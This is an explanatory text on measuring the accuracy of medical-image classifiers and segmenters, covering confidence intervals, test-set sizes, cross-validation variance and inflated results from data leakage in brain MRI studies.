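The team with 600 X-rays has finished its classifier. The classifier labelled 102 of the 120 test images correctly, or 85%. Its true accuracy is the share it would label correctly among all the patients this hospital might X-ray, which is unlikely to be exactly 85%. How far it may be from 85% depends mostly on the number of test images.

### The margin of error

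Suppose the true accuracy is *p*, and the test images are a random sample with one image per patient. Give each image a score of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average score is *p*. A right answer has probability *p* and lies 1 − *p* above the average. A wrong answer has probability 1 − *p* and lies *p* below it. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the average, is therefore:

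*p* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*) × *p*² = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of right answers among *n* images has a variance of *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* gives the measured accuracy and divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

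The team doesn't know *p*, so it uses the measured 0.85 and gets a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Measured accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin of error is therefore ±6.4 points, which gives an interval from 78.6% to 91.4%, called the Wald interval. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many images.

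Showing that a classifier beats chance takes far less data than measuring its accuracy precisely. A classifier that guessed would get 60 of the 120 images right on average, and it would get 70 or more right in only about 4% of test sets. So 70 correct answers, an accuracy of 58%, would beat chance at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the classifier is better than guessing. The probability of getting 102 right by guessing is less than one in a trillion, so the classifier has clearly learned something, although the 120 images only narrow its accuracy to a range of about 13 points.

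### The Wilson interval

The Wald interval is flawed because it calculates the spread from the measured accuracy. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 images can't prove that the classifier is perfect.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by using a separate standard error for each possible true accuracy. It includes every true accuracy for which the measured accuracy would be within 1.96 standard errors. For 85% on 120 images, it runs from 77.5% to 90.3%. The standard error would be 3.8 points if the true accuracy were 77.5% and only 2.7 points if it were 90.3%, so 85% is 1.96 standard errors from each end.

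Finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation. With *q* for the measured accuracy and *z* for 1.96, the solution is:

centre = (*q* + *z*² / (2*n*)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*² / *n*) × √(*q* × (1 − *q*) / *n* + *z*² / (4*n*²))

For the classifier with 20 out of 20 right, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible.

The same formulas work for other scores that count successes, as Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models and their diagnostic value*, point out. But *n* is then the number of images that the score is about. For sensitivity it is the number of diseased images, and for specificity the number of healthy ones. (The list in Varoquaux and Colliot has these two the wrong way round.)

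This makes it hard to show that a model meets a clinical target. Suppose the team's classifier detected 54 of the 60 diseased patients and cleared 48 of the 60 healthy ones. Its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% would exactly meet WHO's minimum for a tuberculosis test used alone. But the interval runs from 80% to 95% for sensitivity and from 68% to 88% for specificity, so its true performance could easily be below the minimum on either. The classifier would have to detect at least 59 of the 60 diseased patients for the whole sensitivity interval to lie above 90%.

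It can be easier to show that a model misses a target than that it meets one. VGG19, the network that Qin and colleagues tested on X-rays from Maryland, detected 46 of 58 people with tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 79%. The confidence interval runs from 67% to 88%, so 58 X-rays were enough to conclude that the network's sensitivity was below 90% at the threshold used.

### How many test images are enough

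Rearranging the margin of error gives the number of test images a team needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / margin²

| Margin of error | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 85% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 196 | 73 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 545 | 203 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,225 | 457 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | about 4,900 | 1,825 |

The rule of thumb of 1,000 to 10,000 images fits test sets rather well. A team that knows nothing about its model's accuracy has to plan for the worst case, 50%, and then needs about 1,000 test images for a margin of ±3 points and almost 10,000 for ±1. None of the rule's known sources derived it this way. But the claim that nobody should trust an accuracy from fewer than 1,000 images is roughly right if it refers to test images and the accuracy is needed to within two or three points. The number of test images needed doesn't depend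 on how many images the network was trained on.

The team with 600 X-rays can't get its margin down to ±2 points. Even if it tested on all 600, the margin would be ±2.9. Splitting them evenly to test on 300 would reduce the margin from ±6.4 to ±4.0, but leave only 300 images for training instead of 480. Cross-validation tests on all 600, but it tests several networks instead of one finished model.

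More test images also don't correct for wrong labels. Varoquaux and Colliot note that these intervals are calculated as if the labels were correct, which is often hard to establish in medicine. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes. A classifier with a true accuracy of 85% will then score 81.5% on average, because some of its right answers are marked wrong and a few of its wrong answers are marked right. With 10,000 such images, the interval would be narrow, centered near 81.5%, and wouldn't contain 85%.

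### A hundred brain scans

Many studies have far fewer test cases than they need according to the table. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compiled the sample sizes of 642 brain-imaging studies, many of them on diagnosing conditions such as autism or schizophrenia from scans. The median was 89 samples, where a sample is a person or a single trial depending on the study.

In the ideal case, where samples are independent and the model is fixed, a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% will score between 68% and 82% on 100 samples about 90% of the time. Varoquaux gives this margin of ±7 points. The usual 95% range would be about ±8.5 points.

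On real brain-imaging data the errors were larger, at about ±10 points. Researchers split each dataset in two, estimated accuracy by cross-validation on one part, and compared it with the accuracy on the other. The errors were larger partly because samples from the same person or session resemble each other, the models varied with their training data, and the second part was a limited sample too. In practice, a brain-imaging team should expect errors closer to ±10 points than to the ±7 due to noise from a test set of 100 alone.

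In a public competition to predict schizophrenia from brain scans, the organisers scored every entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. An entry's two scores often differed, with a margin of around ±15 points. Varoquaux divides this margin by 2 to estimate the error of a single score. But if the two errors are independent and about equally large, the margin should be divided by √2, which gives about ±11 points.

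### Why outlines need fewer test cases

A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, but a segmenter gets a Dice score for each scan, and researchers usually report the mean. The standard error of that mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of scans, so the mean is less precise when the scores vary more from scan to scan.

El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, measured this on an easy and a hard task. For each, they trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself, on 100 MRI scans and used another 50 for validation. The easy task was to outline the front part of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain. The hard one was to outline the swelling around a brain tumour. Dice scores are in percent here:

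| Task | Test scans | Mean Dice score | Standard deviation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 110 | 89.7 | 2.8 | ±0.5 |
| Swelling around a tumour | 334 | 80.3 | 11.9 | ±1.3 |

The tumour task had three times as many test scans, but its margin was more than twice as wide.

The right-or-wrong scores of a classifier with 85% accuracy have a standard deviation of 36 points. The number of test cases needed for a given margin of error grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the classifier needs about 160 times as many test cases as the hippocampus segmenter and nine times as many as the tumour segmenter.

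El Jurdi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of right or wrong answers per image. As in training, a segmented scan provides one answer for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. But the voxels in a scan tend to be wrong together, because a network that misses a tumour gets all of the tumour's voxels wrong. That is probably why the tumour scores varied so much despite the number of voxels.

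They conclude that an interval one point wide (±0.5) requires 100 to 200 scans when the standard deviation is about 3 points, and can require over 1,000 on harder tasks. At a standard deviation of 15 points, the formula gives about 3,500 scans. For a classifier with over 90% accuracy, an interval that narrow requires around 10,000 images.

The hippocampus collection has only 260 scans, but that was enough both to train a good segmenter and to measure its mean score to within about half a point. El Jurdi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers on 3D medical image segmentation that three journals published in 2022, and found that the median test set had only 25 scans. A test set of that size would give a margin of ±1.1 points on the hippocampus task and ±4.7 on the tumour task. Only 11 of the 133 papers reported a confidence interval or a standard error.

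### Ten thousand simulated test sets

All of these formulas are approximations, and they could be badly off for small test sets or unusual scores. Checking them requires measuring their coverage, the share of test sets for which the interval contains the true value. But nobody knows the true value for a real model.

André and colleagues avoided this problem with simulations based on real results. They took 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, including brain tumours on MRI, skin lesions, breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, and 19 trained models for each type of task, which gave 456 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of the model's actual scores or outputs and treated the curve as the true distribution. They could then draw any number of artificial test sets from it.

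They drew 10,000 test sets of each size from 10 to 250 cases. For some measures they went up to 5,000 cases, with 3,500 test sets per size. On each test set they computed intervals with several methods, then counted how many contained the known true value. They couldn't draw the test sets from a textbook distribution such as the bell curve, because none they tried fitted the real scores adequately overall.

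These are the numbers of test cases that a typical combination needed:

| Width of the interval | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (about ±5 points) | About 50 | About 250 |
| 0.05 (about ±2.5 points) | About 250 for the mean Dice score | About 1,000 for balanced accuracy, more for AUC |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

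The classification figures are close to those from the simple formula. For a true accuracy of 80%, the formula gives 246 test images for a margin of ±5 points and 983 for ±2.5. A team can therefore get a similar planning figure without running the simulations, which took about 250,000 hours of computing.

The formula is less useful for planning a segmentation study because the standard deviation varies widely between tasks and models. A quarter of the segmentation combinations needed fewer than 50 cases for a width of 0.05, a fifth of the typical number. A team has to guess the standard deviation from earlier work on a similar task.

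Confidence intervals become reliable with far fewer test cases than they need to become narrow. In a typical case, coverage reached 92.5% with about 25 test cases for the mean Dice score and for AUC, about 50 for balanced accuracy, and about 75 for one measure of the average distance between two outlines. Distances have no upper limit, so a few very poor outlines can distort their mean. A team with 50 test images can usually report an interval with close to the intended coverage, although it may be too wide to support many conclusions.

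### Which intervals held up

Many scores, such as AUC or the median Dice score, don't have a simple formula like Wilson's, so researchers often use the bootstrap. In the running example, the team draws 120 results at random with replacement from its 120 test results, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the accuracy of this new sample and repeats the process, say, 9,999 times. The percentile bootstrap takes the range that contains the middle 95% of these accuracies, which is about 78% to 91%. This takes only seconds because the team doesn't have to retrain the network.

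André and colleagues compared three versions of the bootstrap with several formulas:

| Method | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Keeps every true accuracy that fits the result | Best for accuracy, but clearly better than the bootstrap only with fewer than 25 images |
| Wald | Adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors | Poor |
| Clopper–Pearson | Uses exact binomial probabilities | Covered the truth more than 95% of the time, so wider than necessary |
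| *t* interval | Like Wald, but for means and with a larger multiplier for small samples | Best for the mean Dice score with 10 scans, no real advantage from 50 |
| Percentile bootstrap | Takes the middle 95% of resampled results | The most dependable across different measures |
| BCa bootstrap | Adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew | Often best for means, but failed for medians |
| Basic bootstrap | Flips the percentile interval around the measured score | Usually the worst |
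| Hoeffding | Guarantees at least 95% coverage for any score with fixed limits | Typically over three times as wide as the *t* interval |

With only 10 test cases, even good methods for computing confidence intervals are of limited use. The Wilson interval contained the true accuracy almost 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap, but a typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide.

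In the running example, the basic bootstrap flips the percentile interval around 85%, giving about 79% to 92%. This interval extends further above 85% than below it. It should extend further below, as Wilson's does, because accuracies near 100% vary less than lower ones.

The BCa bootstrap, the default in the popular scientific computing library SciPy, fails for a different reason. It corrects for skew by leaving out one test case at a time and measuring how the score changes. A median barely changes and takes at most three different values as each case is left out in turn, so the correction is mostly noise. BCa's coverage for medians got worse as the test sets grew.

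Hoeffding's guarantee requires a wider interval. In the running example, its margin is ±12.4 points, almost double Wilson's. Width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an interval three times as wide needs about nine times as many cases to match the narrower one.

The worst failures for accuracy came from unbalanced classes. In one skin lesion task, 98.2% of the images belonged to the same class. With 50 test images, the percentile bootstrap's coverage for accuracy was below 60% for several models that were 98% accurate. The likely reason is that about 40% of such test sets contain no rare cases, so a model that always predicts the common class gets all 50 images right. Every bootstrap sample then also scores 100%, and the interval shrinks to that single value, which is above the model's true accuracy. Coverage was even lower for balanced accuracy, at 8% for one model.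 A test set of 50 from this task contains about one image of the rare class on average, and half of the balanced accuracy score depends on that class.

For segmentation, the failures came from outliers, a few scans with scores far from the rest. A small test set may contain none of them, and then its interval is too narrow and its mean too high. The median is much less sensitive to outliers, and its percentile intervals had good coverage in these cases. But a team that reports only the median may hide complete segmentation failures that a doctor would want to know about.

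These coverages are for the fitted curves rather than for real patients. André and colleagues got much the same results with three other ways of fitting the curves. They assumed that all test cases are independent, but in many medical datasets they are not.

### Several images from one patient

Suppose another team also has 600 test images, but from 150 patients with four images each. If its classifier is right about a patient's first image, it is probably right about the other three, so those three add less information than images from three new patients would.

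The design effect, which survey statisticians use for samples of households or schools, measures how much less. With *m* images per patient, and a correlation *r* between the results for two images of the same patient, it is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

The design effect is the factor by which correlation between images of the same patient increases the variance of the measured accuracy. Its formula comes from the same arithmetic as the one for averaging correlated models in a random forest. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent images would measure the accuracy equally well. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 600 images measure the accuracy as precisely as 600 / 2.5 = 240 independent images.

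| Correlation within a patient | Effective number of images | Margin of error at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.2 | 375 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 240 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.8 | 176 | ±5.3 points |
| 1 | 150 | ±5.7 points |

At a correlation of 1, the classifier gets either all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, so the precision of the measurement depends only on the number of patients.

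Taking more images of the same patients soon adds little precision. With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 images from each of the 150 patients, the team would have 15,000 images, but they would measure the model only as precisely as 297 images from different patients. More images per patient could never raise that number above 300, which is the number of patients divided by the correlation.

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many images per patient. The malaria collection has roughly 138 cells per slide. If the correlation between a classifier's results on two cells from one slide were only 0.1, testing on all 27,558 cells would be about as precise as testing on 1,900 independent ones.

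The correlation in the formula is between the classifier's results, so a team can't judge it from how similar the images look. Two nearly identical images will usually get the same answer, but the classifier may also misread two quite different X-rays of one patient, for example because the patient has an unusual chest. The formula also assumes that every patient has the same number of images, which is rarely true in a hospital.

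Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for any of this. André and colleagues warn that the intervals will generally be too narrow when patients have several images, but leave the question of how much too narrow to a separate study. El Jurdi and colleagues say that both the simple formula and the standard bootstrap require independent test cases.

One remedy is to bootstrap patients instead of images. The team draws 150 patients with replacement, includes all of each patient's images, computes the accuracy, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results then reflects the correlation without the team having to estimate it. This works poorly with very few patients, because a bootstrap of ten patients has the same weaknesses as a bootstrap of ten images. The team can also combine each patient's images into a single answer and count patients, which is often closer to what a doctor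 needs.

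## How much results change with the split and the training run

The margin of ±6.4 points around the team's 85% applies to one finished classifier. A team that wants to recommend its method, or show that it beats another, also needs to know how much the result varies when the team repeats the whole procedure.

### Four sources of variation

If the team started again, the accuracy it measures could change with the training images, the test images, the seed (which also fixes the starting weights) and the settings the team chooses.

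To measure how much one source of variation affects results, researchers have to change it while keeping the others fixed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for five tasks: classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs, outlining objects in photographs, two tasks with English sentences, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. They trained each network 200 times for each random element of training. To vary the data, they drew each training set with replacement from the full dataset and tested on examples left out of the draw, so the training and test sets changed together.

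Changing the data had the largest effect. Changing only the starting weights usually produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing only the order of the examples or, on average, repeating the search for the best settings. Half the variance is still 71% of the standard deviation, so if new splits typically moved the accuracy by 3 points, new starting weights could move it by up to about 2 points.

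Most of the effect of the data probably came from the test examples. In the classification tasks, the variation was close to what the standard error formula gives for the number of test examples alone. Varoquaux found something similar in simulations. Replacing the trained classifier with the best possible rule, which doesn't depend on training data, left the errors in the cross-validation estimates about the same size. But none of the five tasks used medical images, and a network trained on only 480 X-rays may depend more on which ones the team picks.

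Even fixing every seed doesn't always make a result repeatable. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different graphics processors and software versions, and they never got their outlining task to repeat exactly.

Researchers often train a network with several seeds and report the average. This reduces the effect of chance in training, but not the effect of the split, which all the runs share. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was at best as precise as averaging two full repetitions, each with a new split and a new search for settings. Varying only the split made the average as precise as two to ten full repetitions, depending on the task. Varying everything except the settings was more precise still, matching 100 full repetitions in the best case. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with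 1,070 hours for 100 full repetitions.

### A detector that failed at 250 images

Hermens (2024) found in *Automatic object detection for behavioural research using YOLOv8* that a single run per dataset size can be badly misleading. Hermens retrained a pretrained detector to draw a box around the tip of a surgical instrument in video frames from a keyhole surgery simulator. The nine training runs used sets of 50 to 350 images, with a fifth of each set kept for validation. With 80 to 150 images, the detector found the tip in almost every frame. With 200 and 250 images it missed the tip in a large share of them, and with 300 and 350 it worked again.

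Hermens then repeated the experiment with another seed. This time the detectors trained on 200 and 250 images worked well, but those trained on 50 and 80 often missed the tip. Someone who saw only the first series might conclude that 80 images are enough and 250 are too many.

The seed controlled which images went into each set and which of them were used for validation. Hermens attributes the failures to this selection, but they could also have come from an unlucky training run. Telling the two apart would require training several times on the same 250 images. Two runs per size are also too few to show how often such failures happen. The same doubt applies to any learning curve with a single training sample per size, including the chest X-ray experiments by Romero and colleagues.

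### Cross-validation step by step

With 600 X-rays and five parts, which researchers call folds, cross-validation works like this:

1. Shuffle the X-rays and cut them into five folds of 120. If patients have several images, keep all of a patient's images in one fold.
2. Train a network on four of the folds, 480 X-rays in total, and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each fold has been the test set once.
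4. Average the five accuracies.

Each round of cross-validation uses different training images, different test images and usually a different random seed. If one fold scores 80% and another 90%, the team can't tell which of these caused the difference. The settings don't vary between rounds if the team fixed them beforehand.

In **repeated cross-validation**, the team reshuffles the X-rays and repeats the whole procedure, perhaps ten times. Averaging the results reduces the effect of how the X-rays happened to be divided into folds. A common variant draws a new random 80/20 split each time, so some X-rays may be in the test set several times and others never. Repeating the procedure doesn't add any patients to the original 600.

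**Nested cross-validation** is for a team that also has to choose settings. The team sets one fold aside, splits the other 480 X-rays into five smaller folds of 96, and compares, say, ten settings by cross-validation on those. It then retrains with the best setting on all 480 and tests once on the fold it set aside. Doing this for all five outer folds takes 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 training runs. The average includes the variation from choosing settings, and the test images don't influence the choice. With a few hundred images, each run may be short enough to make this practical.

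Stiller, Dueñas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning image analysis for filamentous fungi taxonomic classification*, used plain five-fold cross-validation to check a result from 606 images of fungal colonies. They took pretrained networks and trained them to identify each fungus's group at six levels, from phylum to species. Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Always choosing the most common group doesn't raise it. On a single split, with 70% of the images used for training, most scores were between 0.1 and 0.2. They were about 0.1 lower in cross-validation, which removed much of the networks' already small advantage over guessing.

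Scores may have dropped under five-fold cross-validation partly because the single split was a lucky one. The single-split scores were also too high because each was the best that the network reached on the test images at any point in its training. Less training data can't explain the drop, because five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the images.

### Why the spread across folds is misleading

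The five accuracies from five-fold cross-validation come from overlapping data. Dividing their standard deviation by √5 would give a correct standard error only if the five experiments were independent. Any two training sets share 360 of their 480 X-rays, and the 120 X-rays that test one network help to train the other four, so a few unusual patients can affect all five results.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance of the average. With *n* images and *m* images per fold, it is:

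variance = *σ*² / *n* + *ω* × (*m* − 1) / *n* + *γ* × (*n* − *m*) / *n*

Here *σ*² is the variance of the result for a single image. The covariance *ω* measures how much the results for two images in the same fold vary together, and *γ* does the same for two images in different folds.

The spread across the five folds reflects both *σ*² and *ω*, because both add to the differences between the folds' accuracies. It doesn't reflect *γ*, because whatever the folds share moves all five accuracies together. The naive formula therefore leaves out *γ*, which may be tiny but applies to 144,000 pairs of X-rays. At 85% accuracy, *σ*² is 0.1275, so the standard error for 600 X-rays would be 1.5 points if *ω* and *γ* were zero. A correlation of only 0.001 between the results for X-rays in different folds would raise it to 1.8 points.

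No formula can correct for this reliably using the results of one cross-validation. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance is unbiased, meaning right on average, for every kind of data. The proof is short:

1. An unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of squares and products of the results for individual images. They first rule out everything else.
2. If *μ* is the true average result, the squares are on average *σ*² + *μ*², the products within a fold *ω* + *μ*², and the products across folds *γ* + *μ*².
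3. To get the right amounts of *σ*², *ω* and *γ*, the three kinds of term need total weights of 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*.
4. Those weights add up to 1, so the sum also contains *μ*², which doesn't belong there. Removing it would require weights that add up to 0.

Subtracting the square of the measured average doesn't solve the problem, because on average that square equals *μ*² plus the variance the team is trying to estimate. Repeating the cross-validation on the same 600 X-rays doesn't help either, because it doesn't provide a second, independent average. However, the theorem doesn't rule out approximations that work well in many cases.

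Varoquaux measured how wrong the naive formula can be. The simulations trained a simple linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75% on artificial data, then compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new cases, 1,000 times over. One version of cross-validation was leave-one-out, in which every fold is a single case. The other used 50 random 80/20 splits. The table gives the margins, in points, that should contain 90% of the errors:

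| Cases | Leave-one-out: formula | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 splits: formula | 50 splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The formula gave margins about 0.7 times the correct width in the best case, leave-one-out, and only about a quarter of the correct width for the 50 splits. The 50 splits still measured accuracy more precisely than leave-one-out did. Their margins were far too narrow because the formula divides by √50, as if each split had used new patients.

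### A correction for repeated splits

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that takes one line of arithmetic. For *J* random splits whose accuracies have a standard deviation of *s*, the naive standard error is *s* × √(1/*J*). They replace it with:

standard error = *s* × √(1/*J* + test size / training size)

Suppose the team makes ten random 80/20 splits of its 600 X-rays, and the ten accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. The naive standard error is 3 × √0.1 = 0.95 points. The test set is a quarter the size of the training set, so the corrected standard error is 3 × √(0.1 + 0.25) = 1.8 points. With ten results, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, and the correction widens the margin from ±2.1 to ±4.0 points.

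The correction also removes the temptation to make the error look small by adding splits:

| Number of 80/20 splits | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.50 |

The team can run as many splits as it likes, but the corrected standard error will never fall below 1.5 points. (A standard deviation of 3 points isn't a sign of unstable training, either. With 120 test images and 85% accuracy, the choice of test images alone would produce about that much.)

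The extra term comes from the correlation *r* between the results of two splits. If *s*² has its expected value, the true variance of the average is *s*² × (1/*J* + *r* / (1 − *r*)). Because *r* is unknown, Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of the data used for testing, here 0.2, so *r* / (1 − *r*) is 0.25. This estimate of *r* would be exact if the result for an image depended only on the image and the size of the training set. But the result also depends on which images are in the training set, so the corrected error can be too small or too large.

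The correction did well in their simulations, which drew 500 sets of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset. Tests with the naive formula produced far too many false positives, while the corrected tests had error rates that were about right or slightly low. Using more than 15 splits added little. The correction also fits Varoquaux's simulations, although they used a different classifier and different data. For 50 splits, it implies that the naive margin is 0.27 times the correct width, and Varoquaux measured 0.26.

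### What cross-validation estimates

The team won't use any of the five networks from cross-validation. Normally it trains a final network on all 600 X-rays, which leaves no images to test it on. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that the cross-validated accuracy is better understood as the average accuracy of all the networks the same procedure would produce from other samples of 600 patients than as the accuracy of this final network.

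They proved this for ordinary linear regression. Suppose two teams measure the same features for their cases, but the random part of the outcomes differs. Cross-validation on the first team's data is no better a guide to the error of the first team's model than cross-validation on the second team's data. Both estimate how well such models do on average, but neither contains information about whether the first team's model is better or worse than that average.

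In simulations with logistic regression, the cross-validated error tracked the error of the particular model only weakly. Nobody has proved the result for deep networks. If it holds for them, cross-validation would give a team little warning that its final network had turned out badly. The average also tends to slightly understate the final network's performance, because the five tested networks were each trained on 480 images instead of 600.

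Bates and colleagues also developed a better interval. They call the method nested cross-validation too, but its purpose is to measure uncertainty instead of choosing settings:

1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the others to estimate the error.
2. Train a model on all the other folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two figures.
4. Subtract the part of it that comes from the small size of the fold set aside.
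5. Repeat this for every fold and many random divisions, and average the results.

The average estimates how far cross-validation typically is from the true error. This doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, because the average comes from many cross-validations on parts of the data, and it is an unbiased estimate of cross-validation's error on a slightly smaller dataset.

In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, naive intervals, which treated the results for all 90 cases as independent, missed the model's true error 28% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The nested intervals missed it 13% of the time and were about 1.5 times as wide as the naive ones. Intervals from a single 80/20 split were 2.2 times as wide as the naive ones and, when applied to a model retrained on all the data, missed its true error 16% of the time. So cross-validation can be more precise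 than a single split even after correction, though by less than the naive intervals suggest. With ordinary linear regression on 20 features, the naive intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases.

The drawback of nested cross-validation is its computing time. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) points out that the method runs cross-validation many times, with many model fits in each run. With ten folds and the 200 random divisions that Bates and colleagues used, it takes 20,000 fits. That is about 139 days at ten minutes per network, or under six hours at one second per fit, which is realistic for a linear layer on frozen features. Most teams that fine-tune a whole network will have to settle for Nadeau and Bengio's correction.

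### One test set or many splits

A single held-out test set is better than cross-validation for evaluating one finished model. A hospital buying a classifier wants to know how that classifier performs, not how similar ones perform on average. If the test patients are independent, ordinary confidence intervals apply without correction for overlapping folds. A held-out set can also come from another hospital or a later year, whereas random folds from one hospital resemble each other. If the developers have tried many versions of their model, an untouched test set also protects them from picking one that was merely lucky.

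Cross-validation is better than a single split when the dataset is too small to spare a useful test set. If a team holds out 20 of its 100 images and the network classifies 17 of them correctly, the accuracy is 85%, but the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 95%. Cross-validation would test on all 100 images and still train each network on about 80.

Using many random splits is also better for comparing methods. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons using the variation they measured in five tasks. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter, and wrongly indicated an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none. They recommend running both methods on many random splits and counting how often the new one wins. In their simulations with 50 splits, they counted the new method as better only if it clearly won more than half the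 time and could plausibly win at least 75% of the time. This reduced missed improvements to about 30% and false ones to about 5%. They say this approach doesn't apply to models someone else has already trained, because then only the test data can vary.

The team with 600 X-rays can use cross-validation within its 480 training images to choose settings and measure how much accuracy varies between splits and seeds, then test the final network once on the other 120. The margin of error on that network's accuracy will still be ±6.4 points. If the team uses all 600 images for cross-validation instead, it gets a more precise estimate of how well its method works, but it can't separately test the network it gives to doctors.

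## Why results from small datasets are often too high

Random error pushes a measured accuracy up as often as down, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. If the team with 600 X-rays ran a sound test, its accuracy of 85%, with an interval from 77.5% to 90.3%, is imprecise but unbiased. Bias pushes results in one direction, and a confidence interval doesn't show it. Suppose another team tests its classifier on patients who were also in the training set and gets 570 of 600 images right. The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 96%, even if the classifier would get only 70% right on new patients.

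### Slices of the same brain

A brain scan is a stack of slices, so researchers with a few dozen patients can cut up the scans and train on thousands of images. In *Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence*, Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 77 studies whose authors described their datasets as small. They note that this strategy is becoming more common. It does no harm if each person's slices all go into the same set, either training or test. But some researchers shuffle everyone's slices together before splitting them, which puts slices of the same brain in both sets.

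To measure how much this kind of leakage raises accuracy, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three pretrained networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They used eight slices from each scan and ran every experiment twice, once splitting by person and once by slice. The ranges cover the three networks:

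| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS collection | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI collection | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI collection | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, private clinical dataset | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

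In the experiment in the last row, Yagis and colleagues randomly labelled each person "patient" or "healthy", so the scans contained no information about the labels. The networks still classified about 95% of the test slices correctly when the split was by slice. They could only have done so by matching test slices to training slices from the same person, which had the same label. On average, about six of a person's other seven slices were in the training set.

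The table also shows that leakage is especially dangerous with small datasets, because it hides the drop in accuracy that would otherwise show a team it has too little data. When Yagis and colleagues cut the OASIS data from 200 people to 34, accuracy with a correct split fell from about 67% to 55%. With leakage, accuracy did not fall and was 99% with 34 people.

Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in this experiment overfitted badly, and better training might have narrowed the gap. The gap was smaller but still large in a study they cite by Wen and colleagues of 666 people, where balanced accuracy was 79% with a split by person and 100% with a split by slice.

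Yagis and colleagues list nine published brain MRI studies with clear leakage from how the researchers split their data. These studies report accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. One of them, by Hon and Khan, reported 96% on the same 200 OASIS scans, and its published code confirmed the leakage. With the same type of network, Yagis and colleagues got about 97% when they split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by person.

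It can be hard to tell from a paper whether leakage occurred. Nicholas, To and colleagues (2022), in *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease*, tried to replicate a study that had distinguished stages of memory decline on functional MRI with almost 100% accuracy. They used 25 people per diagnosis and 700 slices per person. Across seven comparisons, their median accuracy was 46% when they split the data by person and 84% when they split it by slice.

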